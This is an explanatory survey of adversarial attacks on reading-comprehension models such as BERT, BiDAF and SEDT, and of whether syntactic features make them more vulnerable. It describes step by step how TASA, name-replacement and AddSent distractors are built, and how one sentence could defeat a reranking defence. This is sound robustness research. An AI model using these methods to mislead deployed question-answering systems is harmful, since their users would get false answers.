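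The attack finds such questions by using a tagger to identify names and replacing them with names of the same type from Wikipedia paragraphs, which supply about 5,100 names per type on average. In each round it tries up to 256 random replacements and stops if a resulting question meets the condition. Otherwise it keeps the five most promising questions and changes them again, for up to six rounds. A full search can take 5 × 6 × 256 = 7,680 queries for one question.

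Welbl and colleagues trained the larger BERT on SQuAD 2.0, which allowed it to reply that a question had no answer, and then attacked it. The attack succeeded on 54.7% of the questions BERT had originally answered. It succeeded on 37.3% against the smaller BERT on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

A single round with 32 replacements succeeded on 34% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, so a long search does not explain most of the result. With thousands of attempts, though, some irrelevant name might raise the probability slightly by chance.

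Questions beginning with "what" were harder to attack. They made up 56.4% of the questions on which the attack failed and 42.1% of those on which it succeeded. Welbl and colleagues suggest that a word like "where" indicates the type of answer more clearly than "what" does, so the model can find a plausible span without using the rest of the question.

They also trained BERT on questions with randomly replaced names, labelled as unanswerable. This lowered the attack's success rate from 54.7% to 18.9%, or to 20.7% when the attack used names that had not appeared in the training replacements. F1 under AddSent rose from 66.0 to 70.3, although the training included no added sentences. The model had apparently learned to use more of the question rather than just recognise one kind of attack. However, its F1 on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2.

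### A rewritten answer sentence with a misleading twin

TASA (Twin Answer Sentences Attack) combines a rewrite that should keep the meaning with an added misleading sentence. Cao and colleagues designed it after testing which words in the answer sentence matter most to a model. BERT's F1 fell by only 1.8 points when they deleted everything except the answer and the content words that the sentence shared with the question, but by 16.7 points when they deleted only the shared words.

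The attack therefore makes the true answer sentence less similar to the question and adds a false one that keeps the resemblance:

1. It replaces pronouns in the passage with the names they refer to, so that it can edit each sentence on its own.
2. It finds the content words that the answer sentence shares with the question. It ranks them by how much the probability of the correct answer falls when it hides each one from the model.
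3. It replaces these words with synonyms from WordNet and a paraphrase database. For example, "Tesla investigated" might become "Tesla looked into". After each replacement it keeps the five versions that lower the probability of the correct answer most.
4. It discards versions that read badly, differ too much from the original, or make the question unanswerable according to a separate model.
5. It copies the original answer sentence, keeps the words shared with the question, and replaces other names and nouns with alternatives of the same type. "Tesla investigated" might now become "Charlie investigated". It also replaces the answer with a false one and adds this twin to the end of the passage.

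Cao and colleagues used part-of-speech and entity tags to choose the words to replace in the twin. A parser could identify subjects and objects directly, but they found it less accurate and less effective for the attack. TASA also needs access to the model's answer probabilities.

The table shows F1 on SQuAD. The AddSent column uses ready-made examples, while TASA searches for a new attack on each model, so the comparison favours TASA.

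| Model | Original | AddSent | TASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 76.0 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| BERT, smaller version | 88.2 | 64.6 | 50.9 |
| SpanBERT, larger version | 94.0 | 79.8 | 65.5 |

TASA produced an altered passage for 9,559 of the 10,570 questions it tried on BERT, and the F1 score covers only those questions. Even if BERT had answered all the others perfectly, its overall F1 would have been about 56.

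Both changes contribute to the effect. BERT's F1 was 70.9 when the attack only added the twin and 67.7 when it only rewrote the answer sentence. In the full attack, some passages received only one change because the answer sentence had no suitable words for the other. About half received both, and BERT's F1 on these was 33.0. This fits the explanation that the model chooses the closest match to the question, although the passages that received both changes may have differed in other ways.

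The attack had less effect on longer passages. On NewsQA, where passages average about 600 words, compared with 137 in SQuAD, BERT's F1 fell 12 points, from 65.6 to 53.5. A few replaced words and one extra sentence make up a much smaller part of a passage that long.

### Edits from Wikipedia's revision history

All these attacks select rewrites that cause errors. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, instead used changes that Wikipedia's editors had made for their own reasons. They looked for SQuAD's passages in the revision histories of the source articles and replaced each one they found with the next edited version. They left the questions unchanged and kept only those whose reference answers still appeared in the edited passage.

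They tested 42 models on passages from nine datasets, though not every model on every dataset. Sixteen were from the BERT family, and the others were generative, including GPT-4o from 2024. On the original SQuAD, the F1 of the BERT-family models fell by 0.2% to 1.0% of its previous value. On SQuAD 2.0, the largest overall drop was 1.5%, or 3.1% on answerable questions alone.

Wu and colleagues found larger drops when they tested questions on which edits had caused BERT-family models to fail. On 234 such questions from the original SQuAD, the share of GPT-4o's responses that contained a correct answer fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. They had not used GPT-4o to select the questions, so the result shows that some edits cause problems for very different models. These questions cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because the selection left out most of the harmless edits.

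Thirteen generative models also lost accuracy on unselected edits to other datasets. The average drop ranged from 3.9% on yes-or-no questions to 22.2% on DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Some of these models may have seen the original passages during training, which would make the edited versions seem harder.

Wu and colleagues argue that artificial attacks may never occur in practice, and that testing only against them could miss real weaknesses. An attack can affect a model very differently from ordinary editing. On SQuAD, TASA lowered BERT's F1 by 37 points, while real edits lowered it by less than one.

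Artificial attacks are still relevant to real edits, however. Among answerable questions on which an edit caused a failure, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in only 34.5% of cases, compared with 71.5% where every BERT-family model remained correct. TASA, an artificial attack, also rewrites the sentence containing the answer. Training on artificial changes to words and characters also made models more robust to real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did.

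The type of edit mattered less. Copy-editing and added detail were common among both harmful and harmless edits, and vandalism sometimes helped a model find the correct answer.

### Checking whether the meaning changed

Rewriting a question or passage can accidentally change the answer, or fail to change it when it was supposed to. Either mistake can make a correct model look wrong. The table shows what people judged in each experiment.

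| Study | Task | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyyer and colleagues | sentiment, entailment | whether the original label still applied | 77.1%, 77.7% valid |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | questions about images, sentiment | whether a rule kept the meaning | 8.7 and 17.3 of 20 rules accepted |
| Li and colleagues | question answering | nothing | automatic measures only |
| Welbl and colleagues | SQuAD 2.0 | whether the new question had a different answer or none | 84% valid for replaced names |
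| Cao and colleagues | SQuAD | whether the correct answer stayed the same | 79.1% valid |
| Wu and colleagues | SQuAD 2.0 | whether people could still find the correct answer | 86% valid |

The check by Iyyer and colleagues would be too weak for question answering. One of their paraphrases changes "from figure to backstory" to "from memory to backstory". The paraphrased review is still positive, so its label is correct, but a question about that detail would have a different answer.

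Ribeiro and colleagues ran their human studies on questions about images and on sentiment analysis, where people can judge examples quickly, rather than on SQuAD. Adding a second question mark to a question clearly doesn't change its meaning. Other rules need more care, since people accepted fewer than half of the rules for questions about images. For example, they rejected one that changed "on" to "in".

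Invalid rewrites could account for up to 21 of the 37 points BERT lost under TASA, if it lost full credit on all of the roughly 21% of passages that failed the human check. At least 16 points would remain. About 20% of TextFooler's rewrites failed the same check, which is enough to account for its entire ten-point drop.

The true share of invalid rewrites may be lower, since people also misread ordinary passages. Cao and colleagues did not include unaltered passages to measure this. Their automatic filter was also imperfect, as the model used to check whether a question was still answerable detected only 81.8% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

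Wu and colleagues used two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, but they checked only 210 failures of BERT-family models on SQuAD 2.0. The 86% figure may not apply to DROP, where editing one number could change the result of a calculation even if the old answer still appeared in the passage.

Welbl and colleagues tried replacing names, and also replacing any word with another that had the same part-of-speech tag. The second attack succeeded on up to 95% of questions. But when they inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind themselves, only 51% of the questions it produced were valid. Some of the rest were incoherent, such as "Who built the monks?", and others still had the same answer. Multiplying each success rate by the share of valid questions gives about 48% for replacing any word and 46% for replacing names, so replacing any word has almost no advantage.

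Changing a question's meaning is easier than preserving it. Swapping in a random name almost always changes the meaning, while a synonym has to fit both the sentence and the facts. The evidence that models are overstable (they keep their answer when the meaning changes) is therefore more reliable than the evidence that they are oversensitive (they change their answer when the meaning stays the same), except where the rewrite is as simple as adding a question mark.

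## The argument that added features increase exposure, and the argument against

Most of these attacks succeed because a model treats text that resembles the question as a sign of the answer. Added linguistic features could increase a model's exposure in three ways. They may make this shortcut easier to learn, an attacker can compute them with the same public tools, and the model comes to depend on a parser or database that can be wrong. The opposing argument is that the right feature shows the model what the attacker changed.

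### Sentence structure as a clue to the answer

In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) argue that most SQuAD answers are in sentences with syntax similar to the question's. Training therefore rarely penalises a model for choosing the most similar sentence.

An analysis of SQuAD by Rajpurkar and colleagues only partly supports this. They examined 192 questions by hand and rewrote each as a statement. In 64.1% of cases, the statement's structure still differed from that of the answer sentence. But the shortcut works whenever the answer sentence resembles the question more than the other sentences in the paragraph do, even if the match is imperfect.

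They also measured resemblance automatically. Their program finds a word that the question and the answer sentence share. It then traces one path from that word to "who" or "what" in the question's dependency tree, and another from that word to the answer in the sentence's tree. The distance between the question and the sentence is the number of steps the program must insert or delete to make the two paths match. For "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and a sentence in which students "thronged to Wittenberg", the distance is 0, because both paths run from "Wittenberg" up to the verb and down to its subject.

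The F1 of their logistic regression fell as this distance grew, while people's scores stayed stable. Removing the dependency-path features lowered the model's F1 by 4.6 points, while removing the word-match frequencies lowered it by 2.9. Structure therefore helped at least that model find answers.

Liu and colleagues tested how much a neural network could do with structure alone. They removed all information about words and spelling from a BiDAF-based model. For each word, the network received only the labels of up to ten phrases containing it, starting with the smallest. A word might appear as "noun phrase, prepositional phrase, verb phrase, sentence". The table shows the results on SQuAD's development set.

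| Input | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Correct labels in shuffled order | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| Correct labels in the correct order | 34.2 | 44.5 |

For comparison, Rajpurkar and colleagues' word-overlap method reached an F1 of 20.2. A network that receives no words as input can thus find much of the answer surprisingly often.

This does not prove that the network was matching the passage's structure to the question's, because it may have learned only what answers usually look like, such as short noun phrases. The experiment did not include a run with the question hidden, which would have separated these explanations. Liu and colleagues also ran a version with dependency trees, which reached 44.4. Their method describes each word partly by the word vectors of its dependents, so this version may still have contained information about words.

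The labels also add little when the network has the words as input. They raised average F1 by only 0.4 points, probably because the words convey most of the same information.

### Making a shortcut easier to learn

How well a clue predicts the answer does not fully determine how much a network relies on it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a clue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data from two clues:

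$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the core clue and $z_s$ is the shortcut. Each *w* is a random direction in the input, and each *α* sets the strength of a clue. In one setting, the core clue indicated the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Nonlinear networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically optimal classifier would, and this excess was larger in deeper networks.

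Parse labels could have a similar effect. They give a network the sentence structure it would otherwise have to infer from the words, which makes structural resemblance more available without making it more predictive. This is only an analogy, since Hermann and colleagues used artificial data and images rather than text.

Word matching offers a closer parallel. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, raised a recurrent network's F1 on SQuAD from 58.2 to 71.8 by adding only the exact-match flag. They then examined 55 errors from their finished system, which also used a weighted version of the flag, and traced 35 to a simple heuristic of choosing a phrase of the right type near words from the question. The same heuristic could explain 44 of 50 correct answers. The flag made the network much more accurate, but probably by encouraging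 the behaviour that AddSent exploits. Weissenborn and colleagues did not count such errors in a network without the flag, so they did not show that the flag caused them.

Labels for single words can also hide the attacker's change. Jia and Liang's pair of sentences about Tesla and Tadakatsu moving to Chicago differ in two of their nine words, the name and the year. A correct tagger labels both names as persons and proper nouns and both years as dates, and the parse trees are the same. A model that gives more weight to these labels will therefore represent the sentences as more similar.

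Entity types have the same limitation. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) makes SQuAD questions easier by deleting every sentence that contains another name of the right type. A model can then answer by recognising the type alone. AddSent does the reverse by adding another name of that type.

A shortcut that is easy to learn may also be easy to unlearn. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that could be solved by any of three shortcuts: choosing an answer from the first sentence, choosing one from the sentence that shared the longest run of words with the question, or choosing the only name of the right type. On questions that only one shortcut could solve, the models did best when the answer was in the first sentence.

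Shinoda and colleagues then varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut failed. The easier a shortcut was to learn, the fewer counterexamples the models needed before they did equally well on questions where it worked and questions where it failed. If parse labels make structural matching easier to learn, they might therefore do little harm when the training data contains enough lookalike sentences, though ordinary SQuAD contains few.

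### Matching the features with public tools

An attacker can usually see the features that a model will receive. Chen and colleagues tagged their text with Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit, Liu and colleagues parsed theirs with it, and AddSent uses it too. Without querying the model, an attacker could parse a draft sentence, compare its labels with those of the question, and edit the sentence until the labels match.

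This does not necessarily make an attack easier. A sentence that copies the question's words usually also copies much of its structure, and AddSent's rules already preserve the question's phrases. Matching the added features helps the attacker further only if the model relies on them for information the words did not already provide.

The rules of the attack also limit what an attacker can match. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" would match the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" perfectly, but it would break the rules by answering the question and contradicting the passage. A valid distractor must differ from the question in some way that changes the meaning. An attacker can freely match a feature that measures resemblance, but not one that responds to every change of meaning. Real features detect only some of these changes, so an attacker can look for a change they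 miss.

### Depending on a parser or database

A feature-augmented model can go wrong even when its network works as intended, because the network may receive incorrect labels. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, examined 100 errors of a model that used taggers, WordNet and another database, ConceptNet, to compare each question with possible answer sentences. They traced 71 of them to these tools:

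- In 28 cases, the tools missed basic verbs, adjectives or other words.
- In 31 cases, they failed to group words into a name or date, such as "15 June 1520".
- In 12 cases, they did not find the correct relation between two words.

The other 29 errors came from the model itself. Some of the 71 errors attributed to the tools might have occurred without them, because when a tool misses a word, the model may lose only the tool's help and give the same wrong answer it would have given without the tool. An incorrect label is more dangerous because it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. An attacker may be able to cause such errors by choosing text that the parser mislabels.

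The quality of the labels also affects whether a feature is worth adding. *Syntax-Enhanced Pre-trained Model* (2020) cites an argument by Sachan and colleagues that syntax improves pretrained models mainly when it comes from high-quality human annotation. A system that receives new text has to use automatic parses, so it may gain less accuracy while still depending on the parser.

### Features that show what the attacker changed

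AddSent replaces names with nearby words in GloVe, and models like BiDAF take GloVe vectors as input, so the attack tends to choose substitutes that these models can barely distinguish from the originals. Antonyms also have similar vectors, because people use them in similar contexts. A feature that compares the words directly avoids this problem, since "Tesla" and "Tadakatsu" are different names however close their vectors are.

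In Hermann and colleagues' terms, such a feature makes the core clue, rather than the shortcut, more available. It could apply to most of the misleading sentences Jia and Liang examined, which usually contained an antonym or a changed name, number or date.

A model must still learn what an added feature means. Wang and Bansal, who added flags for WordNet synonyms and antonyms, argue that ordinary SQuAD has too few misleading sentences for a model to learn this. If a conflict between the question and a nearby sentence rarely matters during training, the model is unlikely to learn to use a flag that marks it.

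This example uses invented scores to compare the two arguments. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" In the passage, two of Tesla's uncles raise money in January 1880 so he can leave Gospić for Prague. The distractor is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

The question's four content words are "city", "Tesla", "move" and "1880". The true answer sentence contains "Tesla" and "1880", while the distractor contains "city" and a form of "move". Each sentence gets 0.5 for containing half of the words and 0.5 for giving a city as the answer, so they tie at 1.0.

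| | Prague | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer type | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score from words and type** | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| Structure match | 0 | +0.3 |
| **Score with structure** | **1.0** | **1.3** |
| Conflicting names and dates | 0 | −1.0 |
| **Score with structure and conflicts** | **1.0** | **0.3** |

The structure feature gives the distractor a higher score because the distractor has the same subject, verb and destination pattern as the question. In the true sentence, "Tesla" only describes the uncles and "Prague" depends on a different verb, so the model answers "Chicago". Adding a penalty of 0.5 for each conflicting name or date lowers the distractor's score by 1.0, because it has the wrong person and the wrong year. The model then answers "Prague".

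Two tagging errors would reverse the result again. If the tool treated "January 1880" and "1880" as different dates, the true sentence's score would drop to 0.5. If it also failed to recognise "Tadakatsu" as a name, the distractor would lose only 0.5 and score 0.8.

Zhou and colleagues built a similar penalty into real models. They adjusted the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each answer *y* to a question *x*:

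$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_l \lambda_l f_l(x,y)\Big)$$

The functions $f_l$ compare the question with the sentence containing the answer. One covers names and dates, another synonyms and antonyms, and a third verbs. Each function is positive when the question and sentence agree and negative when they conflict, and the weights $\lambda_l$ are learned. Suppose a model gives the distractor a probability of 0.6 and the true answer 0.4. If the weighted sum is −1 for the distractor and 0 for the true answer, the distractor's 0.6 shrinks to 0.22. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 then gives the true answer 0.64.

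They compared this method with the usual approach of adding tags to each word's vector. The table shows F1 for three versions of Mnemonic Reader, a recurrent network, all trained on adversarial examples.

| Linguistic knowledge | Original questions | Attacks that change meaning | Attacks that keep meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 69.0 | 63.6 |
| Tags for each word | 71.8 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
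| Penalties for conflicts | 72.8 | 72.4 | 69.7 |

The tags improved F1 on original questions and on attacks that used synonyms, but lowered it on attacks that changed the meaning. One would expect this if tags make different words look alike. The comparisons between question and sentence improved all three F1 scores. Another recurrent network, R-Net, showed the same pattern in F1, although its exact-match score on meaning-changing attacks rose from 57.3 to 57.5 with the tags.

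The experiment supports both arguments, depending on the feature. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the penalty method also adds trainable parts to the model. The 74 values added to each word's vector also included word-frequency measures, so syntax and entity types alone may not account for the drop.

Entity information can also guide training without becoming an input. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, ordinary training on AddSent examples raised a pretrained model's exact-match score on AddSent from 68.90 to 88.43. Training guided by an entity recogniser raised it to 89.89, so the entity information contributed little of the total gain. The training data also included 10,570 SQuAD questions, the same number as in the development set from which AddSent comes. If they were the same questions, the scores would overstate how well the method works on new text.

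### Results that would support each argument

A fair test of whether a feature makes a model more vulnerable compares the same model trained with and without it on the same data. Comparing unrelated models can't show whether the feature or some other difference caused the result.

| Argument | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The feature makes a shortcut easier to learn | The model with the feature loses more F1 to distractors that copy the question's structure. The difference shrinks when the same words appear in another structure, or after training on lookalike sentences. |
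| Attackers can match the feature | An attack that searches for matching labels does more damage than AddSent, and the increase is larger for the model with the feature. |
| The parser or database can fail | Incorrect labels lower F1 even when the text stays the same. |
| The feature reveals the attacker's change | F1 improves mainly on distractors with changes that the tool can detect, especially after training on lookalike sentences. |

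More than one of these arguments could be true of the same model. An antonym flag might help when an attack replaces "domestic" with "foreign", have no effect when the attack changes a name, and cause an error when WordNet lists the wrong relation.

### The standard attack and new attacks

A feature can improve a model's score under AddSent and still leave it open to a different attack. The first effect is a comparison of Adv(*f*) for the two models, with AddSent as the adversary in both cases. The second depends on the worst result that any permitted attack can produce:

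$$\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{Adv}_A(f)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that follow the rules and $\mathrm{Adv}_A(f)$ is the model's average F1 under attack *A*. Nobody can try every attack, so an experiment can show only that the minimum is at least as low as the worst score found. To compare two models fairly, researchers also have to search equally hard for attacks on each.

The difference matters for a simple defence that Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021) tested in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*. They took a model's ten most probable answers and used an entity recogniser to count how many words from the names in the question appeared in the sentence containing each answer. They then chose the answer with the highest count, using the model's original ranking to break ties.

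On passages with AddSent distractors, this raised BERT's F1 from 40.9 to 61.2 and BiDAF's from 21.4 to 45.4. It helped much less against another attack, which adds short, mostly meaningless word sequences designed to work on many passages. There, BiDAF's F1 rose by 1.7 to 5.3 points for three types of question and fell by 0.3 points for "why" questions. Majumder and colleagues concluded that AddSent may be too easy a test, because a more complicated defence could succeed by learning the same simple rule.

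The defence also lowered BERT's F1 on unaltered passages from 89.4 to 80.2, because a wrong sentence sometimes shares more names with the question than the right one does. At these rates, the defence would improve the overall average only if more than about 31% of passages contained a distractor. It did not noticeably affect BiDAF's score on unaltered passages.

Neither test used an attack designed to defeat the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could repeat the question's names and change something else. For example, the sentence "Tesla declined to move to the city of Chicago in 1880" does not contradict the passage and has no conflicting name or date. In the invented scoring system, it would get 1.0 for containing all four content words and 0.5 for naming a city. Even with no credit for structure, its total of 1.5 would exceed the true sentence's 1.0.

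The penalty does not create this weakness, because the sentence would score highest even without it. Showing that a feature creates a new weakness requires an attack that works on the model with the feature and fails on the same model without it.

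## Comparing published models with and without syntactic features

Some of Jia and Liang's sixteen models receive part-of-speech tags or parse trees, while others receive only words. If syntactic features make a model more vulnerable, the scores of models that have them should drop more under AddSent, an attack that turns the question into a misleading sentence.

This comparison is only observational, because each team chose its features, network and training method together.

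### Which models use syntax

Four of the designs use syntactic features:

- **The logistic regression** uses both constituency and dependency trees.
- **Dynamic Chunk Reader**, by Yu and colleagues, adds a part-of-speech tag and an entity tag to each word's vector. It also adds flags for capital letters and for words that match the question, either exactly or in their dictionary form. Removing the entity tags lowered its ordinary F1 by 1.0 point.
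- **jNet** uses a constituency tree of the question.
- **SEDT**, by Liu and colleagues, uses dependency trees of both the question and the passage.

jNet comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Question Understanding and Adaptation in Neural-Network-Based Question Answering*. Its network starts with the question's words and merges them two branches at a time, following the tree, until a single vector represents the whole question. The model then compares this vector with each passage word to decide how much weight the word gets. Because jNet does not parse the passage, an attacker who adds a sentence there cannot change the tree.

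Adding a syntax tree to jNet raised its F1 only slightly, from 77.36 to 77.67. A simpler input that gave only the question type, such as "who" or "when", raised it to 77.58 instead.

BiDAF, Match-LSTM and RaSoR use no syntactic features. *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (Lee, Salant and colleagues, 2016) introduced RaSoR, which scores every span of up to 30 words. RaSoR gives each passage word an average of the question words most similar to it. Removing this average lowered F1 from 74.9 to 56.6. A model can therefore depend heavily on similarity to the question even without linguistic features.

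The Mnemonic Reader (Hu, Peng and Qiu, 2017) also uses no tags or parse trees. Its only added features are an exact-match flag and the question type, which it takes from question words such as "who" and "when".

### Scores under AddSent

The table orders Jia and Liang's results by the share of its original F1 that each model retained. A dash marks the three designs excluded from the comparison of features.

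| Model | Syntactic features | Original F1 | AddSent F1 | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemonic Reader, single | none | 78.5 | 46.6 | 59.4% |
| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | none | 79.1 | 46.2 | 58.4% |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | part-of-speech and entity tags | 69.3 | 37.8 | 54.5% |
| MPCM, single | – | 77.0 | 40.3 | 52.3% |
| RaSoR | none | 76.2 | 39.5 | 51.8% |
| ReasoNet, single | – | 78.2 | 39.4 | 50.4% |
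| ReasoNet, ensemble | – | 81.1 | 39.4 | 48.6% |
| jNet | constituency tree of the question | 78.6 | 37.9 | 48.2% |
| Ruminating Reader | – | 78.8 | 37.4 | 47.5% |
| Logistic regression | constituency and dependency trees | 50.4 | 23.2 | 46.0% |
| BiDAF, single | none | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.4% |
| SEDT, single | dependency trees | 76.9 | 33.9 | 44.1% |
| SEDT, ensemble | dependency trees | 80.1 | 35.0 | 43.7% |
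| BiDAF, ensemble | none | 80.0 | 34.2 | 42.8% |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | none | 75.4 | 29.4 | 39.0% |
| Match-LSTM, single | none | 71.4 | 27.3 | 38.2% |

Counting each design once is better because an ensemble and a single model of the same design are not independent evidence. Among single models, the four designs with syntactic features retained an average of 48.2% of their F1, and the four without them retained 48.7%. Adding the three other designs to either group would change that group's average by less than one percentage point.

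This near-tie depends on which models are included. Without the Mnemonic Reader, the average for models that lack syntactic features would drop to 45.2%, and syntax would appear to help. If we instead removed Dynamic Chunk Reader, the average for models with syntactic features would drop to 46.1%, and syntax would appear to hurt.

The comparison also depends on the measure used. In absolute terms, the designs with syntactic features averaged an F1 of 33.2 under attack, and those without averaged 36.9. Most of this difference comes from the logistic regression, which was much weaker before the attack. Without it, the designs with syntactic features would average 36.5.

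None of these eight designs uses WordNet, as the later Knowledge Aided Reader does, so the comparison covers only tags and trees.

### How SEDT adds dependency trees to BiDAF

SEDT and BiDAF are the closest match in the table, because SEDT keeps BiDAF's attention method and adds syntactic information to its input. It processes each word of the question and passage as follows:

1. A parser finds the word's dependents, which are the words attached directly to it in the dependency tree. In "Elway led the Broncos to victory", the dependents of "led" are "Elway", "Broncos" and "victory".
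2. The model represents each dependent by its GloVe vector, joined to a vector for its grammatical relation, such as "subject".
3. A recurrent network processes the dependents in sentence order and in both directions. Its final states form a syntactic vector.
4. The model appends this vector to the word's own vector and continues as BiDAF would.

BiDAF's attention layer then compares words partly by their dependents. In the example of Tesla's move to Prague, this should favour the distractor about Tadakatsu, because its verb has the same kinds of dependents as the question's verb.

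The syntactic vectors make the adversarial sentence more closely resemble the question, but they also contain information about the names themselves. The network could therefore in principle learn that "Tesla" and "Tadakatsu" conflict, although AddSent picks names with similar vectors.

Liu and colleagues also built a constituency version, SECT, which uses the same phrase labels as their experiment without words. They trained each model five times with the same word and character settings and measured ordinary F1 on the development set:

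| Model | Average F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 76.79 | 0.08 |
| BiDAF with part-of-speech tags | 75.80 | 2.65 |
| SECT | 77.19 | 0.21 |
| SEDT | 77.42 | 0.19 |

Adding syntax trees improved results slightly. Adding only part-of-speech tags made results less stable, although the best run with them scored slightly higher than the best run of plain BiDAF.

Liu and colleagues' examples suggest that the two kinds of tree help in different ways. SECT mostly corrected answer boundaries. Where BiDAF returned "the architect or engineer acts as the project coordinator", SECT stopped after "engineer". Such corrections improve exact match but would not prevent a model from choosing the wrong sentence.

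One of the errors SEDT corrected is closer to the kind an attack tries to cause. The passage states that more than 50% of an area "is sown for wheat, 33% for barley and 7% for oats". Asked what percentage of farmland grows wheat, BiDAF answered "33%" and SEDT answered "50%". The dependency tree links each percentage to its crop, which may have helped SEDT avoid choosing a nearby percentage for the wrong crop. But Liu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the benefits of syntax, so the examples do not show how often it helps.

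### Too few questions to separate SEDT from BiDAF

Jia and Liang tested SEDT but not SECT. The table also includes AddOneSent, the version with a randomly chosen sentence.

| Test | SEDT, single | BiDAF, single | Difference | SEDT, ensemble | BiDAF, ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 75.5 | +1.4 | 80.1 | 80.0 | +0.1 |
| AddSent | 33.9 | 34.3 | −0.4 | 35.0 | 34.2 | +0.8 |
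| AddOneSent | 44.8 | 45.7 | −0.9 | 46.5 | 46.9 | −0.4 |

Under AddSent, the single SEDT did slightly worse than BiDAF and the ensemble slightly better. To judge whether such differences mean anything, we need to know how much the scores would vary with a different sample of questions. For an average F1 of *m*, written as a fraction, over *n* questions, the standard error is at most

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

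This is an upper limit because scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every score is either 0 or 1. With *m* = 0.34 and *n* = 1,000, the limit is 0.015, or 1.5 points of F1.

The two models answered the same questions, so some of the sampling error cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. If *ρ* is the correlation between their scores on individual questions, the standard error of the difference is about

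$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{2m(1-m)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Jia and Liang do not report this correlation, so the next table shows the 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors) for several possible values.

| Correlation | Margin of error for the AddSent difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | ±4.2 points |
| 0.5 | ±2.9 points |
| 0.8 | ±1.9 points |

The observed differences of 0.4 and 0.8 points are well within all of these margins. The 0.8-point difference would stand out only if the correlation exceeded about 0.96. Jia and Liang considered 1,000 questions sufficient because they were measuring large effects. That sample is large enough to detect a 40-point drop, but not a difference of less than one point between two models. Even with all 10,570 questions in the development set, the margin at a correlation of 0.5 would be about 0.9 points.

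Retraining the same model can also change its score. When Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF for a different experiment, its F1 under AddSent was 34.8 instead of 34.3. This 0.5-point difference is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the single SEDT model and BiDAF.

The single SEDT model lost 43.0 points under AddSent, 1.8 more than BiDAF, which lost 41.2. This is the result that most supports the view that syntactic features make models more vulnerable. But the difference is within the margin of error, which is again about three points if the losses correlate at 0.5, and the SEDT ensemble lost 0.7 points less than the BiDAF ensemble.

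The two models may also differ in training as well as syntactic features, because Jia and Liang used parameters released by BiDAF's developers and ran SEDT from its public code. The BiDAF that Liu and colleagues trained themselves would have been a better control.

The results do limit the likely size of the effect. At a correlation of 0.5, the 95% range for SEDT's advantage under AddSent is −3.3 to +2.5 points for the single models and −2.1 to +3.7 for the ensembles. Dependency trees therefore probably changed BiDAF's score under attack by less than four points in either direction, whereas AddSent lowered the score of every SEDT and BiDAF model by more than 40 points.

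### Why the Mnemonic Reader did best

Sampling error cannot easily explain the Mnemonic Reader's lead. Its single-model version scored 46.6 under AddSent, 6.3 points above the next-best design, MPCM. Even if the two models' scores were uncorrelated, the margin of error on that gap would be only 4.3 points.

Jia and Liang suggest that the reason is its self-alignment layer. In BiDAF, information about distant parts of the passage mainly has to travel through a recurrent network, one word at a time. The Mnemonic Reader instead compares every passage word directly with every other. For passage words *i* and *j*, with vectors $c_i$ and $c_j$, the similarity is

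$$B_{ij} = c_i^\top c_j \quad (i \neq j)$$

The model turns these similarities into weights and gives each word a weighted average of the other words in the passage. A learned gate controls how much of this average to mix into the word's own vector. The model repeats this process several times, including the comparison with the question.

According to Jia and Liang, this may help the model find all the evidence for the correct answer and so give it a higher probability than the fake one. In the Tesla passage, for example, "In January 1880" opens the sentence that contains the correct answer, "Prague", but many words separate them. The distractor contains a person, a city and a year in only nine words. Direct comparisons could reduce the distractor's advantage from having its matching words so close together.

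Neither team tested this explanation by removing the layer and running AddSent again. Hu and colleagues later developed the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, which changed both the attention and the training method. It reached an F1 of 58.5 under AddSent. They removed parts of that model one at a time, but measured the effect only on ordinary questions.

The Mnemonic Reader differs from BiDAF in several other ways, any of which might have contributed to its robustness. It uses the exact-match flag and the question type, combines vectors differently, and revises its choice of answer in more than one step.

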